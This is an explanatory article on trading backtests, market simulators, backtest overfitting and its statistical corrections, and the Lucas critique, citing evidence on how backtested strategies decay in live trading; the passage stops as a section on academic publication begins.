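# Market simulators, backtest overfitting and the Lucas critique for learned strategies

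## What are backtests, market simulators and the Lucas critique?

A backtest is a calculation of what a trading strategy would have earned on past data. A market simulator is a program that imitates a market so that a strategy can trade in it without risking real money. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is the argument that relations economists estimate under one government policy can change under another, because people adjust to the policy. All three concern the same practical difficulty. A fund testing a trading rule and a finance ministry testing a tax both want to know how a rule will perform before they adopt it, but the records available to them come from a time when nobody was using it.

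Rules that pass such tests often disappoint in use, and regulators treat the results with suspicion. The US rule on advertising by futures advisers, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 4.41*, requires a warning that the designers of simulated trades had the benefit of hindsight and that, because nobody executed the trades, the results may misjudge market factors such as a lack of liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price). Morgan Lewis' *Unfinished Business* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a proposed rule for US brokers, reports that FINRA, the brokers' regulator, still appears to doubt that backtested performance is a reasonable basis for projecting returns.

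### A rule that buys after good news

One trading rule is to buy a company's shares at the next available price whenever it reports a quarterly profit above the analysts' forecast, and to sell them five days later. If a share costs $100 and sells for $102, the return on the trade (the gain divided by the purchase price) is 2 per cent.

An experienced trader could write this rule by hand. It becomes a learned strategy when an algorithm fits it to data or simulated experience. For example, a program might test many thresholds for the profit surprise and many holding periods on past data, then keep the combination that earned the most, such as buying only when profit beats the forecast by 4 per cent and holding for seven days.

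The backtest of that combination is what it earns on the old records. BCLP's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Hypothetical Performance* reproduces a similar definition from US securities regulation, in which backtested performance comes from applying a strategy to data from earlier periods when the adviser did not actually use it. The last condition matters because it means the strategy was not part of the market that produced the data.

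If the program chose its two numbers using prices from 2016 to 2020, those years are in-sample data. The years 2021 to 2025, which it did not use, are out-of-sample data. The fund can then move to paper trading, where it runs the rule every morning on current prices and records the trades it would have made. After that, it can move to live trading, where it sends real orders and pays for the trades.

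Return alone is a poor measure of a strategy, because a rule can earn a lot by taking large risks. Investors usually use the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what short-term government debt pays) divided by the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how much they vary around their average. If the news rule earns 8 per cent a year, the risk-free rate is 3 per cent and the standard deviation is 10 per cent, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, says that William Sharpe designed the measure as a forecast of reward for risk, and that investors later began to calculate it from past returns. Someone deciding whether to trade needs the forecast, but a backtest gives the historical figure. Kidd also warns that the ratio is unsuitable for lopsided returns. A strategy that gains a little every month but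 loses heavily in a rare crash can have an excellent Sharpe ratio before the crash.

### Order books and simulated traders

An exchange keeps a limit order book for each share, which lists the waiting buy and sell orders at each price. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and waits if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades immediately at the best price on offer.

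In an example from Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues' *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019), the highest bid is for 18 shares at $585.33, and sellers offer 200 shares at $585.94, 200 at $585.98 and 200 at $586.10. The midpoint between the best bid and the best offer is about $585.64. Suppose the news rule sends a market order to buy 500 shares. It buys the first 200, the next 200 and half of the last 200, at an average price of about $585.99. Balch and colleagues note that the simplest backtests fill every order at the midpoint or at the last traded price. Filling this order at the midpoint would understate its cost by about 35 cents a share, or 6 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of one per cent). A fund that put its whole capital into new purchases on each of 250 trading days would lose about 15 per cent of that capital a year to trading costs that the backtest left out.

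A better backtest can use the recorded book to correct this error. But the order has also changed the book. The lowest remaining offer is now $586.10, and anyone watching can see that someone just bought 500 shares. Market impact is the change in price that a trader's own orders cause, and part of it depends on what other traders do next.

One way to represent those traders is an agent-based model, which simulates many individual decision-makers whose interactions produce an aggregate result, here the price. *Reinforcement Learning for Economic Policy* (Tilbury, 2022) gives the example of simulated stockbrokers, each trying to get the highest return. The stockbrokers may follow fixed instructions or learn how to behave.

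The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. For example, a program might have to sell 10,000 shares within a simulated hour. Every minute it chooses how many to offer, and its reward is the money it receives. After many thousands of simulated hours, it favours whatever pattern of selling brought in the most money. The method needs far more trials than anyone would pay for with real money, which creates demand for simulators. Some simulators replay recorded orders, and others contain artificial traders that respond to the program. The same tools are also used for economic policy. The applications Tilbury lists include the AI Economist, a project that used reinforcement learning to search for a good tax policy.

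### Three reasons why the rule may fail

Suppose the news rule has an excellent backtest and then loses money in live trading. The cause may be luck, an outside change or a reaction to the rule, and the fund's accounts look the same in each case.

Luck alone can produce a good backtest if the fund tried many rules. Suppose good news doesn't help predict the following week's prices, and the program tried 1,000 versions of the rule. If each version has an independent 50% chance of making money each year, about 31 of them will show a profit in all five years from 2016 to 2020. The fund then picks the best of these. This is backtest overfitting, which means choosing a strategy because it fits accidents of the past data. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) sets out one formal version of the idea, in which the best strategy in-sample can be expected to rank below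 average out-of-sample.

A backtest can exaggerate a strategy's performance even without a long list of candidates to choose from. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) examines a single model whose parameters are estimated from a limited stretch of data. In its case study, after a ten-year backtest, the expected Sharpe ratio on new data is 30 per cent of the in-sample ratio, so some of the strategy's performance is real but the fitting has exaggerated it.

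A rule based on a real pattern can also stop working because of an outside change. In this example, investors read company reports slowly, so prices took a week to absorb good news. Then a new law requires companies to publish their results in a form that computers can read, and prices adjust within seconds. The pattern the rule relied on disappears, as it would have even if the fund had never existed.

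In the case of a reaction, the pattern is also real and no law changes, but the profit disappears because the fund trades on the pattern with a billion dollars. Its purchases push the price up before it has finished buying. Other traders notice that shares jump after each good report and buy ahead of the fund. Shareholders hold out for higher prices. Company managers may even learn how big a surprise triggers the buying and nudge analysts towards forecasts the company can beat by that amount.

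### What fresh historical data can show

The obvious check is to run the chosen rule on historical data that played no part in the choice. This is a good test for luck, because only about one of the 31 versions with an unbroken record up to 2020 would keep it up through 2025. The data must be fresh, however. A fund that tries the rule on 2021 to 2025, adjusts it and tries again has begun to turn those years into in-sample data. The test also requires a lot of data for a modest strategy. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the figure in the example above, needs 43 years of backtest before a researcher can be 99.9 per cent confident that the result differs from noise.

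Fresh data can show the effect of an outside change only if the change happened during the period they cover. If the law on machine-readable reports had come into force in 2023, the test would show profits fading halfway through, but if it comes into force in 2027, no archive available today contains the fall in profits.

Historical data cannot contain the market's reaction to the fund's own trading, however many years of data the fund buys, because the fund was not trading the rule between 2021 and 2025. Other funds may have used similar rules in those years. The data would then include the market's response to those funds, which the tester will see as an outside change, but not its response to the additional money this fund would trade.

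Replaying the records in a simulator does not show how the market would have reacted to a new order. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) explains that the replayed orders arrive in a book that differs from the one their senders saw, and that traders would have noticed a real new order and responded to it. Researchers still accept this limitation for convenience. For instance, *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) replays recorded books and acknowledges that its environment leaves out how other participants would adjust.

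Balch and colleagues compared the two situations by sending large orders into a replayed market and into a market of 100 simple artificial traders. In the replay, the price jumped and then moved back towards its original path. The price settled at a new level in the other market, where the artificial traders could respond to the order. Neither result proves what a real market would do. The researchers concede that the decisive experiment is impossible, because nobody can observe how the price would have moved without the order.

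*Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) reasonably argues that replay should be accurate if small orders have little effect on the orders that follow. That is plausible for an order of a hundred shares but not for one of a billion dollars, and the size between the two at which the assumption fails has to be measured.

Like a backtest, paper trading can't show how the market would react to a strategy's orders, because no order reaches the exchange. Its only advantage is that it uses current data. *Order-book modelling and market making strategies* (2018) concludes that running a strategy in the market is probably the only way to validate it. Even then, a fund whose profits shrink may struggle to tell whether the market has reacted to its trading or it has had bad luck.

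### The same problem for a government

The Lucas critique is the general form of the reaction problem for government policy. Economists had for decades fitted equations to past behaviour and used them to simulate untried policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas objected that these equations summarise decisions people made while expecting the old policy. A new policy changes what people expect and decide, so it also changes the equations. For example, firms that believe a tax credit for machinery is permanent have no reason to hurry, while firms that expect it to lapse will buy now, so evidence from a permanent credit would mislead a government planning a temporary one. Lucas added that a model's success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can compare policies. Similarly, a good backtest is no evidence of how the market will respond. The Uneasy Money blog post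 *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) says that policymakers cannot count on a relationship to persist once they adopt a policy that aims to exploit it. The same point applies to traders who try to exploit a pattern in the market.

A trader and a tax authority thus face the same problem at different scales. The trader can begin with orders too small for anyone to notice, watch what happens over thousands of trades, and stop within the hour. A national tax applies to everyone liable for it on the day it takes effect, and a government may get only one trial in several years. The trader also does better if others don't recognise the trading rule, whereas Lucas thought a government could hope to predict the response only to policies that citizens understood, and he advised policymakers to be open with the public.

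For both, the question is whether a simulated market or institution can stay valid once a new actor changes how others behave. In principle it could, if the simulator were built on invariants, which are features of behaviour that stay the same when the strategy or policy changes, and derived everyone's adjustments from them. An exchange's order-matching rules are a fair candidate, at least until the exchange changes them, and a much stronger one than the habits of its traders.

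The answer affects forecasts of what AI systems could learn without real-world trials. Programs have mastered games such as Go through simulated play alone, but the rules of Go stay the same however well anyone plays. If markets and institutions are not similarly stable, a system that had practised in simulation would still need slow and expensive experience with real people before it could act well in them.

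## How does searching past data produce strategies that fail?

The fund in the earlier example kept the best of 1,000 worthless versions of its news rule, so it picked one of the luckiest. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem, and it arises whenever people run many tests and report the best result. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a headache pill that comes in many colours. If each colour's trial has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding that the pill works, about one colour in 20 will appear to cure headaches.

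### The best of many worthless rules

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* how well the best of a set of worthless strategies should appear to perform in a backtest. They started with a single rule whose true Sharpe ratio is zero and whose returns are independent and normally distributed. The annual Sharpe ratio measured over y years then varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y, which is 1 for a one-year backtest and 0.45 for a five-year one.

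If a researcher tries N independent rules of this kind on one year of data, the highest Sharpe ratio will on average be about

E(N) ≈ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the level that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, e is about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. On average, one rule in N exceeds the level Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) by luck. The other level in the formula is slightly higher. The maximum of many normal draws roughly follows a Gumbel distribution, whose mean lies a fraction γ of the way from the lower level to the higher one.

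Suppose N trading rules are backtested on y years of data, and every rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The best Sharpe ratio among them is on average E(N)/√y, where E(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With 45 rules, E(N) is about 2.24, so the best Sharpe ratio on five years of data averages 1.0. With 1,000 rules, E(N) is about 3.26 and the average rises to 1.46.

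The same equation gives the minimum backtest length needed to keep the best Sharpe ratio among N worthless rules at or below S on average. Setting E(N)/√y equal to S and solving for y gives y = (E(N)/S)².

| Independent trials | Average best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Average best Sharpe ratio, five years of data | Years needed to hold the average best at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
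| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

Bailey and colleagues write that anyone who tries more than 45 rules on five years of data is almost guaranteed to find a worthless one with a Sharpe ratio of 1. This is too strong for a search only slightly larger than 45, because 1 is the average Sharpe ratio of the best of 45 worthless rules. The chance that at least one of the 45 reaches it is about 44 per cent. With 1,000 rules, it is practically certain. Bailey and colleagues also describe their minimum backtest length as necessary but not sufficient to avoid overfitting, so a longer backtest can still be overfit.

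In one demonstration, researchers tuned a monthly trading rule on 1,000 days of random prices. The rule had four settings: the day of the month on which to enter the market, how long to stay in, the loss at which to get out, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of the 8,800 combinations had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test designed for a single strategy gave a probability of less than 1 per cent that its true ratio was below zero, even though the random prices contained no pattern to exploit.

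How the winning strategy performs afterwards depends on the market. When the researchers simulated independent random walks, the winners' in-sample Sharpe ratios ranged from 1.2 to 2.6, and their out-of-sample ratios scattered around zero. An investor who used one could expect to lose only the trading costs. When the researchers instead made each series drift back towards a long-run level, the best in-sample performers tended to lose money. They conclude that a good backtest from an uncontrolled search is a sign of future losses, but this follows only where such reversals occur. They think these reversals are common in finance, but their simulation assumed them.

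### Recombining the data to test the choice

A researcher who has kept the results of every trial can check how much the winner's lead depends on the particular days in the sample. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) proposed combinatorially symmetric cross-validation for this. The procedure would work as follows for the 1,000 versions of the news rule.

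1. Put the daily returns from 2016 to 2020 in a matrix, with one row for each day and one column for each version tried.
2. Cut the matrix across its rows into 16 equal blocks in date order, so that each block covers nearly four months.
3. List every way of choosing 8 of the 16 blocks. There are 12,870. In each of these splits the 8 chosen blocks are the in-sample half and the other 8 are the out-of-sample half.
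4. In each split, find the version with the highest Sharpe ratio on the in-sample half, then rank it against all the other versions on the out-of-sample half.
5. Count the splits in which the in-sample winner falls below the out-of-sample median. Their share of the total is the probability of backtest overfitting.

If choosing the in-sample winner is no better than picking a version at random, the winner will fall below the median out of sample about half the time. For the monthly rule tuned on random prices, the probability of this was 55 per cent. The researchers then generated a new random series with a small real rise in the first five days of each month, and the probability fell to 13 per cent. They suggest rejecting a strategy when the probability exceeds 5 per cent, but that threshold would also reject the second backtest, which they present as valid.

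The 12,870 splits all reuse the same five years, so they provide much less evidence than 12,870 separate tests. In simulations where the researchers could compute the right answer independently, the procedure's average estimate was off by about 2 percentage points, and by 10 at worst.

The probability of backtest overfitting describes the process of choosing a strategy and compares the candidates only with one another. If every version loses money but one reliably loses the least, that version will rank high in both halves of the data and the probability will be low. The probability will be high if all the versions are good but nearly identical, because chance then decides their order. A researcher can also distort the figure by leaving out failed trials or adding candidates that are bound to fail.

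The procedure also cannot detect a mistake that affects the whole backtest. If the backtest leaves out trading costs, it does so in every block. A strategy that uses tomorrow's prices wins in both halves of every split. Gençay (2026) demonstrated this in *What survives honest evaluation?* by planting a strategy with access to future information. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed both this test and the deflated Sharpe ratio.

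### Raising the bar for the winner

The deflated Sharpe ratio tests the winning strategy itself. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, designed it to correct for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The calculation starts with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless trials would reach on average:

SR₀ = √V × E(N)

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The deflated ratio then measures how confidently the winner's own Sharpe ratio, SR, exceeds that bar:

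DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²) )

T is the number of daily returns, and both Sharpe ratios are per day. Skewness is negative when large losses outweigh large gains. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and rises with the frequency of extreme returns. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both increase the denominator, so the Sharpe ratio of a strategy that risks rare crashes must exceed the threshold by more.

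In an example from the tutorial *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days, with a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. It is the best of 100 trials whose annual Sharpe ratios had a variance of 0.5, so the threshold is 0.71 × 2.53, or about 1.79 a year. The strategy exceeds this, but its deflated Sharpe ratio is only 0.90, below the conventional 0.95. If the researcher had tested only this strategy, the threshold would have been zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio above 0.9999.

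Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, make a similar correction using p-values. A p-value is the probability that a worthless strategy would do at least this well by luck. If a single test has a p-value of p, the best of N independent tests has a p-value of 1 − (1 − p)^N. An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years has a p-value of 0.0008 if only one strategy was tested, but 0.15 if it is the best of 200. A strategy tested only once would have a p-value of 0.15 if its Sharpe ratio were 0.32, so Harvey and Liu would cut the reported ratio from 0.75 to 0.32, or by about 60 per cent.

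They recommend this instead of the industry's rule of thumb, which is to halve every backtested Sharpe ratio. Assuming 50 trials, they calculate that a strategy of buying shares that are cheap relative to earnings loses half its Sharpe ratio of 0.43. A strategy of betting against high-risk shares, which has a ratio of 0.78 over a longer record, loses only 8 per cent.

### Why a hold-out set wears out

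Many researchers skip these calculations and keep back part of the data, called a hold-out set, for a final test. Testing rules on the hold-out repeatedly turns it into in-sample data, and the formula for the maximum shows how quickly. If researchers try ten worthless rules on a one-year hold-out, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of 1.57 on average, the same as if they had tried all ten on any other year.

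Harvey and Liu note that outsiders can hardly tell when a researcher has reused the held-out data. Bailey and colleagues add that an experienced researcher already knows how markets behaved in the held-out years and may design the strategy accordingly. A language model that has read about those years could do the same. One way to avoid this problem is to test the strategy on data that do not exist yet. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who announced a strategy at a conference and said they would publish its results on the following six months of data.

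Statisticians have also looked for ways to keep a hold-out useful for longer. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, describes two. The reusable hold-out is designed to stay valid while an analyst adapts to its earlier answers. The Ladder reveals only whether a new candidate beats the previous best by a set margin, and this coarser answer gives the researcher less to fit.

### Automated search and related trials

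A rule with seven on-off switches has 128 versions, and the best of 128 worthless rules has, on average, a Sharpe ratio of 2.6 on one year of data. Flexible learners such as neural networks have far more settings. A single training run goes through many values of these settings and outputs only the last, so counting it as one trial understates the search.

Combinatorially symmetric cross-validation examines the choice among finished strategies, not the fitting of each one, so it does not solve this by itself. Bailey and colleagues advise that each column of the matrix should hold only the final result of a guided search. But if every network has trained on all five years, neither half of any split is out-of-sample, and the estimated probability of overfitting will be too low. The researcher would have to retrain the networks within each split.

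Automation also makes trials cheap. In Gençay's experiments, a language model generated strategies and revised them using their backtest results. A search of 100 candidates took 28 to 80 minutes and cost about $1.80 with one model and $6.80 with another.

However, many of those trials resemble one another. A version of the news rule that holds shares for seven days earns nearly the same returns as one that holds them for eight, so trying both is only slightly more likely to produce a good result by luck than trying one. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is N/(1 + (N − 1) × ρ), where N is the number of trials and ρ is the average correlation between their returns. Gençay's table, which uses this formula, gives between about 14 and 32 independent trials for searches of roughly 100 candidates, while the paper's summary gives 6 to 8.

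The number of independent trials affects the verdict on a strategy. On five years of data, the best Sharpe ratio from 100 independent trials would average 1.13, and the best from 7 would average about 0.62. A strategy with a ratio of 0.9 would therefore beat the benchmark for 7 trials but not the one for 100. For the monthly rule on random prices, the formula would predict a best Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 if all 8,800 combinations were independent. The actual best was 1.27, which is what about 100 independent trials would give, although one random series is too little data to establish the equivalent number of trials.

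Gençay also tried applying the correction during the search, so that the program could accept a strategy only if it passed a threshold calculated from all the trials so far. Of 37 searches with the threshold, 36 ended without an acceptable strategy, while all 16 searches without it reported one. The threshold needs safeguards, because a program can lower it by submitting mediocre, nearly identical strategies that reduce the variance of the trials.

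None of the selected strategies, whether or not the bar was applied, had a Sharpe ratio clearly different from zero on later data. This is weaker evidence against them than it appears, because the later data for US shares covered four years, and over that period a measured Sharpe ratio has to reach about 1 to be distinguishable from zero. A useful strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 would usually have failed this test too.

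### Objections to the corrections

All these corrections depend on the number of trials, which outsiders rarely know. Bailey and colleagues treat this as a fault in reporting and say nobody can assess a backtest without the number. Software such as Gençay's can now record every trial automatically. But the record of one search omits the trials of everyone else who has studied the same prices, including those whose published findings suggested the strategy. Harvey and Liu cite at least 316 published factors for explaining share returns and think researchers may have tried thousands more. They estimate the missing trials with a statistical model and offer a program that shows how the result changes with the assumed number of trials.

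When the number of trials is large, miscounting them has a limited effect because the expected best Sharpe ratio grows slowly with the count. On five years of data, going from 1,000 trials to 10,000 raises the average best Sharpe ratio only from 1.46 to 1.73. Reporting 10 trials when there were 1,000 is much more misleading, since it halves the average that a strategy has to beat.

Another objection is that strict tests discard good strategies. In Harvey and Liu's example, with 20 years of data, volatility of 10 per cent a year and 300 tests, a strategy must earn 7.4 per cent a year to count as significant, against 4.4 per cent if it were the only one tested. A real strategy earning 6 per cent would fail the stricter test. Keeping back a hold-out sample can also cause researchers to miss good strategies, because it leaves less data for finding them.

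Bailey and colleagues showed in simulations that a search can easily miss a good strategy. They mixed one strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 among 99 with a ratio of zero. With about four years of data, the probability of overfitting was between 0.7 and 0.8, and doubling the data reduced it to between 0.4 and 0.5. Their set-up somewhat exaggerates the difficulty because they forced each worthless strategy to have a ratio of exactly zero over the whole period, so any that did well in one half of the data had to do badly in the other.

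Harvey and Liu reply that the right degree of strictness depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, limits the chance of accepting even one worthless strategy. The Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli method limits the expected share of worthless strategies among those accepted. Of the six strategies in their example, five pass when tested separately, four with Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli and one with Bonferroni. They prefer the more lenient method for investors, who can tolerate a few failures, and would keep the stricter one for cases such as a space mission, where a single faulty part could be catastrophic.

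Changing markets pose a harder problem. If a fund picks the best of 1,000 rules and that rule has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the minimum backtest length is 42 years, which would take the data back to the early 1980s. Few people would expect a rule for today's electronic markets to work in the markets of that time. Bailey and colleagues concede that cross-validation doesn't help with changes that come after the data end. The best available response is to test more widely instead of further back. Harvey and Liu suggest using other, uncorrelated markets, and Gençay concludes that confirming a moderate strategy takes either decades of new data or many separate bets.

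### Comparing methods of validation

There are two main ways to test a learned strategy on past data. Walk-forward testing fits the strategy on one period, tests it on the next, then moves both periods forward and repeats. It respects the order of events but follows only one path through history. Combinatorial purged cross-validation tests many combinations of blocks and removes training data that overlap with the test period. It provides more comparisons, but the strategy often trains on years that come after the ones it is tested on. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) reports that Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco found the combinatorial method better at limiting overfitting in a 2024 comparison on synthetic data, but that walk-forward remains the industry standard. With synthetic data, researchers know which strategies are really good, but the ranking of the two methods may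 not hold in markets that change in ways the generator left out.

Choosing strategies by a different score has brought smaller gains than the headline figures suggest. *The GT-Score* (2026) ran 5,340 walk-forward optimisations over nine periods to test a score intended to reduce overfitting. Strategies chosen by Sharpe ratio returned an average of 95.2 per cent in training and 17.1 per cent in validation, while those chosen by GT-Score returned 50.7 and 18.5 per cent. The paper emphasises that the ratio of validation to training return doubled. Almost all of that improvement came from the lower training return, so the new score made the backtest more realistic but the strategies only slightly more profitable.

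*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple testing and still produce materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs. Agreement between the programs would not rule out overfitting, since they could all reproduce the same lucky result.

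## How much of a backtested profit survives in live trading?

The most direct way to measure how far backtests mislead is to track many strategies after their designs are final. Researchers have done this for amateurs' trading programs, products that banks sell to large investors and patterns published in finance journals. In the main studies, the bank products kept about a quarter of their backtested Sharpe ratio, and the published patterns kept about two fifths of their original return. It is harder to establish how much luck, outside change and other traders' reactions each contributed to the decline.

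### Amateurs' trading programs

Quantopian ran a website where members of the public could write and backtest trading programs. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues at Quantopian examined 888 of these programs, each with at least six months of out-of-sample results. A program's backtested Sharpe ratio was almost no help in predicting its later performance. It explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in out-of-sample performance, a correlation below 0.16.

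The short follow-up explains some of this. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months varies around its true value with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the programs' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even backtests that measured them perfectly would explain only 11 per cent of the variation in six-month results. The backtests also contained useful information beyond their Sharpe ratios. When Wiecki and colleagues trained machine-learning models on many features of each backtest, the models explained 17 per cent of the variation in data held back from training. Volatility, the largest loss and whether the program hedged were all useful predictors. Some of these may have been useful only in the market conditions of the time. Hedged programs, for example, look good whenever the market falls.

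The best evidence of overfitting is that the more backtests people had run, the further their trading programs fell short of the backtested results. Picking the luckiest of many backtests would produce this pattern, but people who run many backtests may also write more complicated programs.

The winner of Quantopian's first contest explained on the company's forum that he had chosen his shares by searching the web for lists of those that had done well during the backtest period. This is look-ahead leakage, because nobody could have had those lists when the period began. His trading program did very well in the one-month contest and then collapsed as the market fell.

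He suggested that Quantopian ignore backtests and choose programs by their out-of-sample months, but recognized that this would also select lucky ones. If all 888 programs were worthless and unrelated, the best six-month Sharpe ratio among them would average about 4.6. Wiecki replied that a backtest is still useful for checking how a strategy is built, for example whether it depends on the market rising. He advised users to run fewer backtests and test each finished strategy once on the latest six months of data.

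Guecioueur (2023), in *Machine Traders, Human Behavior, and Model (Mis)Specification*, studied a dozen trading contests on a similar platform, Quantiacs. Contestants wrote programs to trade futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date). They could use machine-learning software but could not intervene once a contest began. The median entrant had a negative out-of-sample Sharpe ratio in many contests, while the top tenth of entrants exceeded 1.4 in ten of the contests.

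Luck can explain many of the differences between contestants who traded in the same market with the same data, but an outside change cannot easily explain them. In most contests, the Sharpe ratios of the middle half of entrants spanned at least 2. Over six months, chance alone would produce a span of about 1.9 for the middle half of a group of equally good, unrelated strategies. However, Guecioueur also found that the same people designed better programs as they gained experience. Novices gained nothing when Quantiacs added economic indicators to the available data, because they favoured familiar indicators over ones that predicted returns. A contest score still differs from a fund's record, because a fund pays fees and its orders can move prices.

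### Strategies sold by banks

Investment banks sell rule-based strategies to pension funds and other large investors, usually with a backtest. Many of these strategies aim to earn the return on a known style, such as buying cheap shares. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared the backtests of 215 such strategies with their performance after launch. They chose them from a database of about 3,000, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years.

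LeCompte reports in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* that the median Sharpe ratio fell by 73 per cent, from 1.20 in the backtests to 0.31 after launch. Only 18 strategies did as well as their backtests, and 65 had negative ratios. The fall was at least 50 per cent in every asset class, so the industry's habit of halving a backtested ratio left it too high.

These live records are long enough to rule out bad luck after launch as the main explanation. If every strategy had a true ratio of 1.20, only about one in 200 would show a negative ratio over 4.6 years. The records are much less useful for telling one strategy from another, because even if every strategy had a true ratio of 0.31, about 54 of the 215 would still show a negative ratio by chance, not far below the actual 65.

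Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* reports that the most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. Overfitting would produce this difference, because each additional rule or setting offers another way to fit the past. Novy-Marx (2015), in *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, identified one way overfitting happens even without a long search. Researchers usually set each signal to bet in whichever direction made money in the sample. With ten unrelated, worthless signals and five years of data, the signals have an average Sharpe ratio of 0.36 after this adjustment, but an equal combination of all ten has a ratio of about 1.1.

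The equity value strategies' exposure also changed. They behaved like a bet on cheap shares in their backtests, but after launch that exposure was no longer statistically significant. A bad run for cheap shares could explain poor returns but not the change in exposure, which might be due to overfitting or a change in the market. LeCompte cautions that some of the overall decline may have occurred because the market adapted.

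Strategies that banks had withdrawn did even worse. Risk.net's *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* reports that banks had retired about two in five of their strategies since 2010, and that the retired strategies' Sharpe ratios had fallen 90 per cent from the backtest. After grouping near-duplicates, the database held about 300 live and 110 retired strategies. Weighting by those numbers gives an overall fall of roughly 78 per cent, so leaving out the retired strategies understated the fall only moderately. Banks also had reasons other than poor performance to retire strategies. Lennkh, whose firm collected the data, said that tougher regulatory guidance in 2013 had made indices more expensive to run and that banks may have dropped those with no money invested.

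Strategies with low Sharpe ratios can still be useful in combination, because their gains and losses can partly offset one another. Suppose 200 equally volatile strategies each had a ratio of 0.31. An equally weighted combination would have a ratio of about 0.96 if the average correlation between their returns were 0.1, but only about 0.44 if it were 0.5.

### A larger sample of bank strategies

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with 1,726 strategies from ten institutions between 2009 and 2025. Liu works for an asset manager, which supplied the data. After every strategy was adjusted to a volatility of 10 per cent a year, the average return fell from 4.1 per cent in the year before launch (a Sharpe ratio of 0.41) to 1.0 per cent in the year after (0.10). The proportional fall is close to the earlier study's, although Liu compared single years and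 the earlier study used full records.

Liu argues that the backtests mostly reflected good conditions for a whole type of strategy. The fifth of strategies launched after the weakest years for their type improved by about 0.8 percentage points, while those launched after the strongest years lost between 3.5 and 4.5 points. Some of this gap would appear even if the market had not changed, because a strategy launched after an exceptional year has further to fall. Liu found no sign that banks timed launches to each strategy's own peak, but the banks could still have launched more products of a type that had recently done well.

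Liu's regressions support the argument less than Liu claims. Among strategies of the same type launched in the same year, an extra 10 percentage points of return before launch was associated with an extra 1.4 points in the first live year. The figure dropped to 0.3 when Liu measured live returns relative to those of similar strategies. But Liu adjusted returns to 10 per cent volatility only in the first calculation. If most strategies were less volatile than that, this difference alone would make the second figure smaller. The regression that Liu treats as the most informative test of launch conditions also contradicts the stated conclusion, since strategies launched after strong years lost less relative to their peers.

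Liu tested for crowding by counting how many strategies of each type were launched in the same year. The number had no effect on the average decline. This is a weak test of the market's reaction, because Liu had no data on the amounts invested, and ten launches may attract less money than one. The returns leave out trading costs, so investors would have earned less than the live figures.

Retail products show a similar drop. InvestmentNews' *Smart-beta funds don't live up to the backtesting* (2020) describes a study of strategies that fund companies packaged as exchange-traded funds. On average, the strategies beat the market by 2.77 per cent a year before listing and trailed it by 0.44 per cent, after fees, once listed.

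### What happens when everyone can read about a strategy

Bank products have a single launch date, so returns can fall from that date both because the backtest was lucky and because other traders copy the strategy. An academic study has two dates, the end of its sample and its publication. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used the gap between them to estimate the two effects separately.

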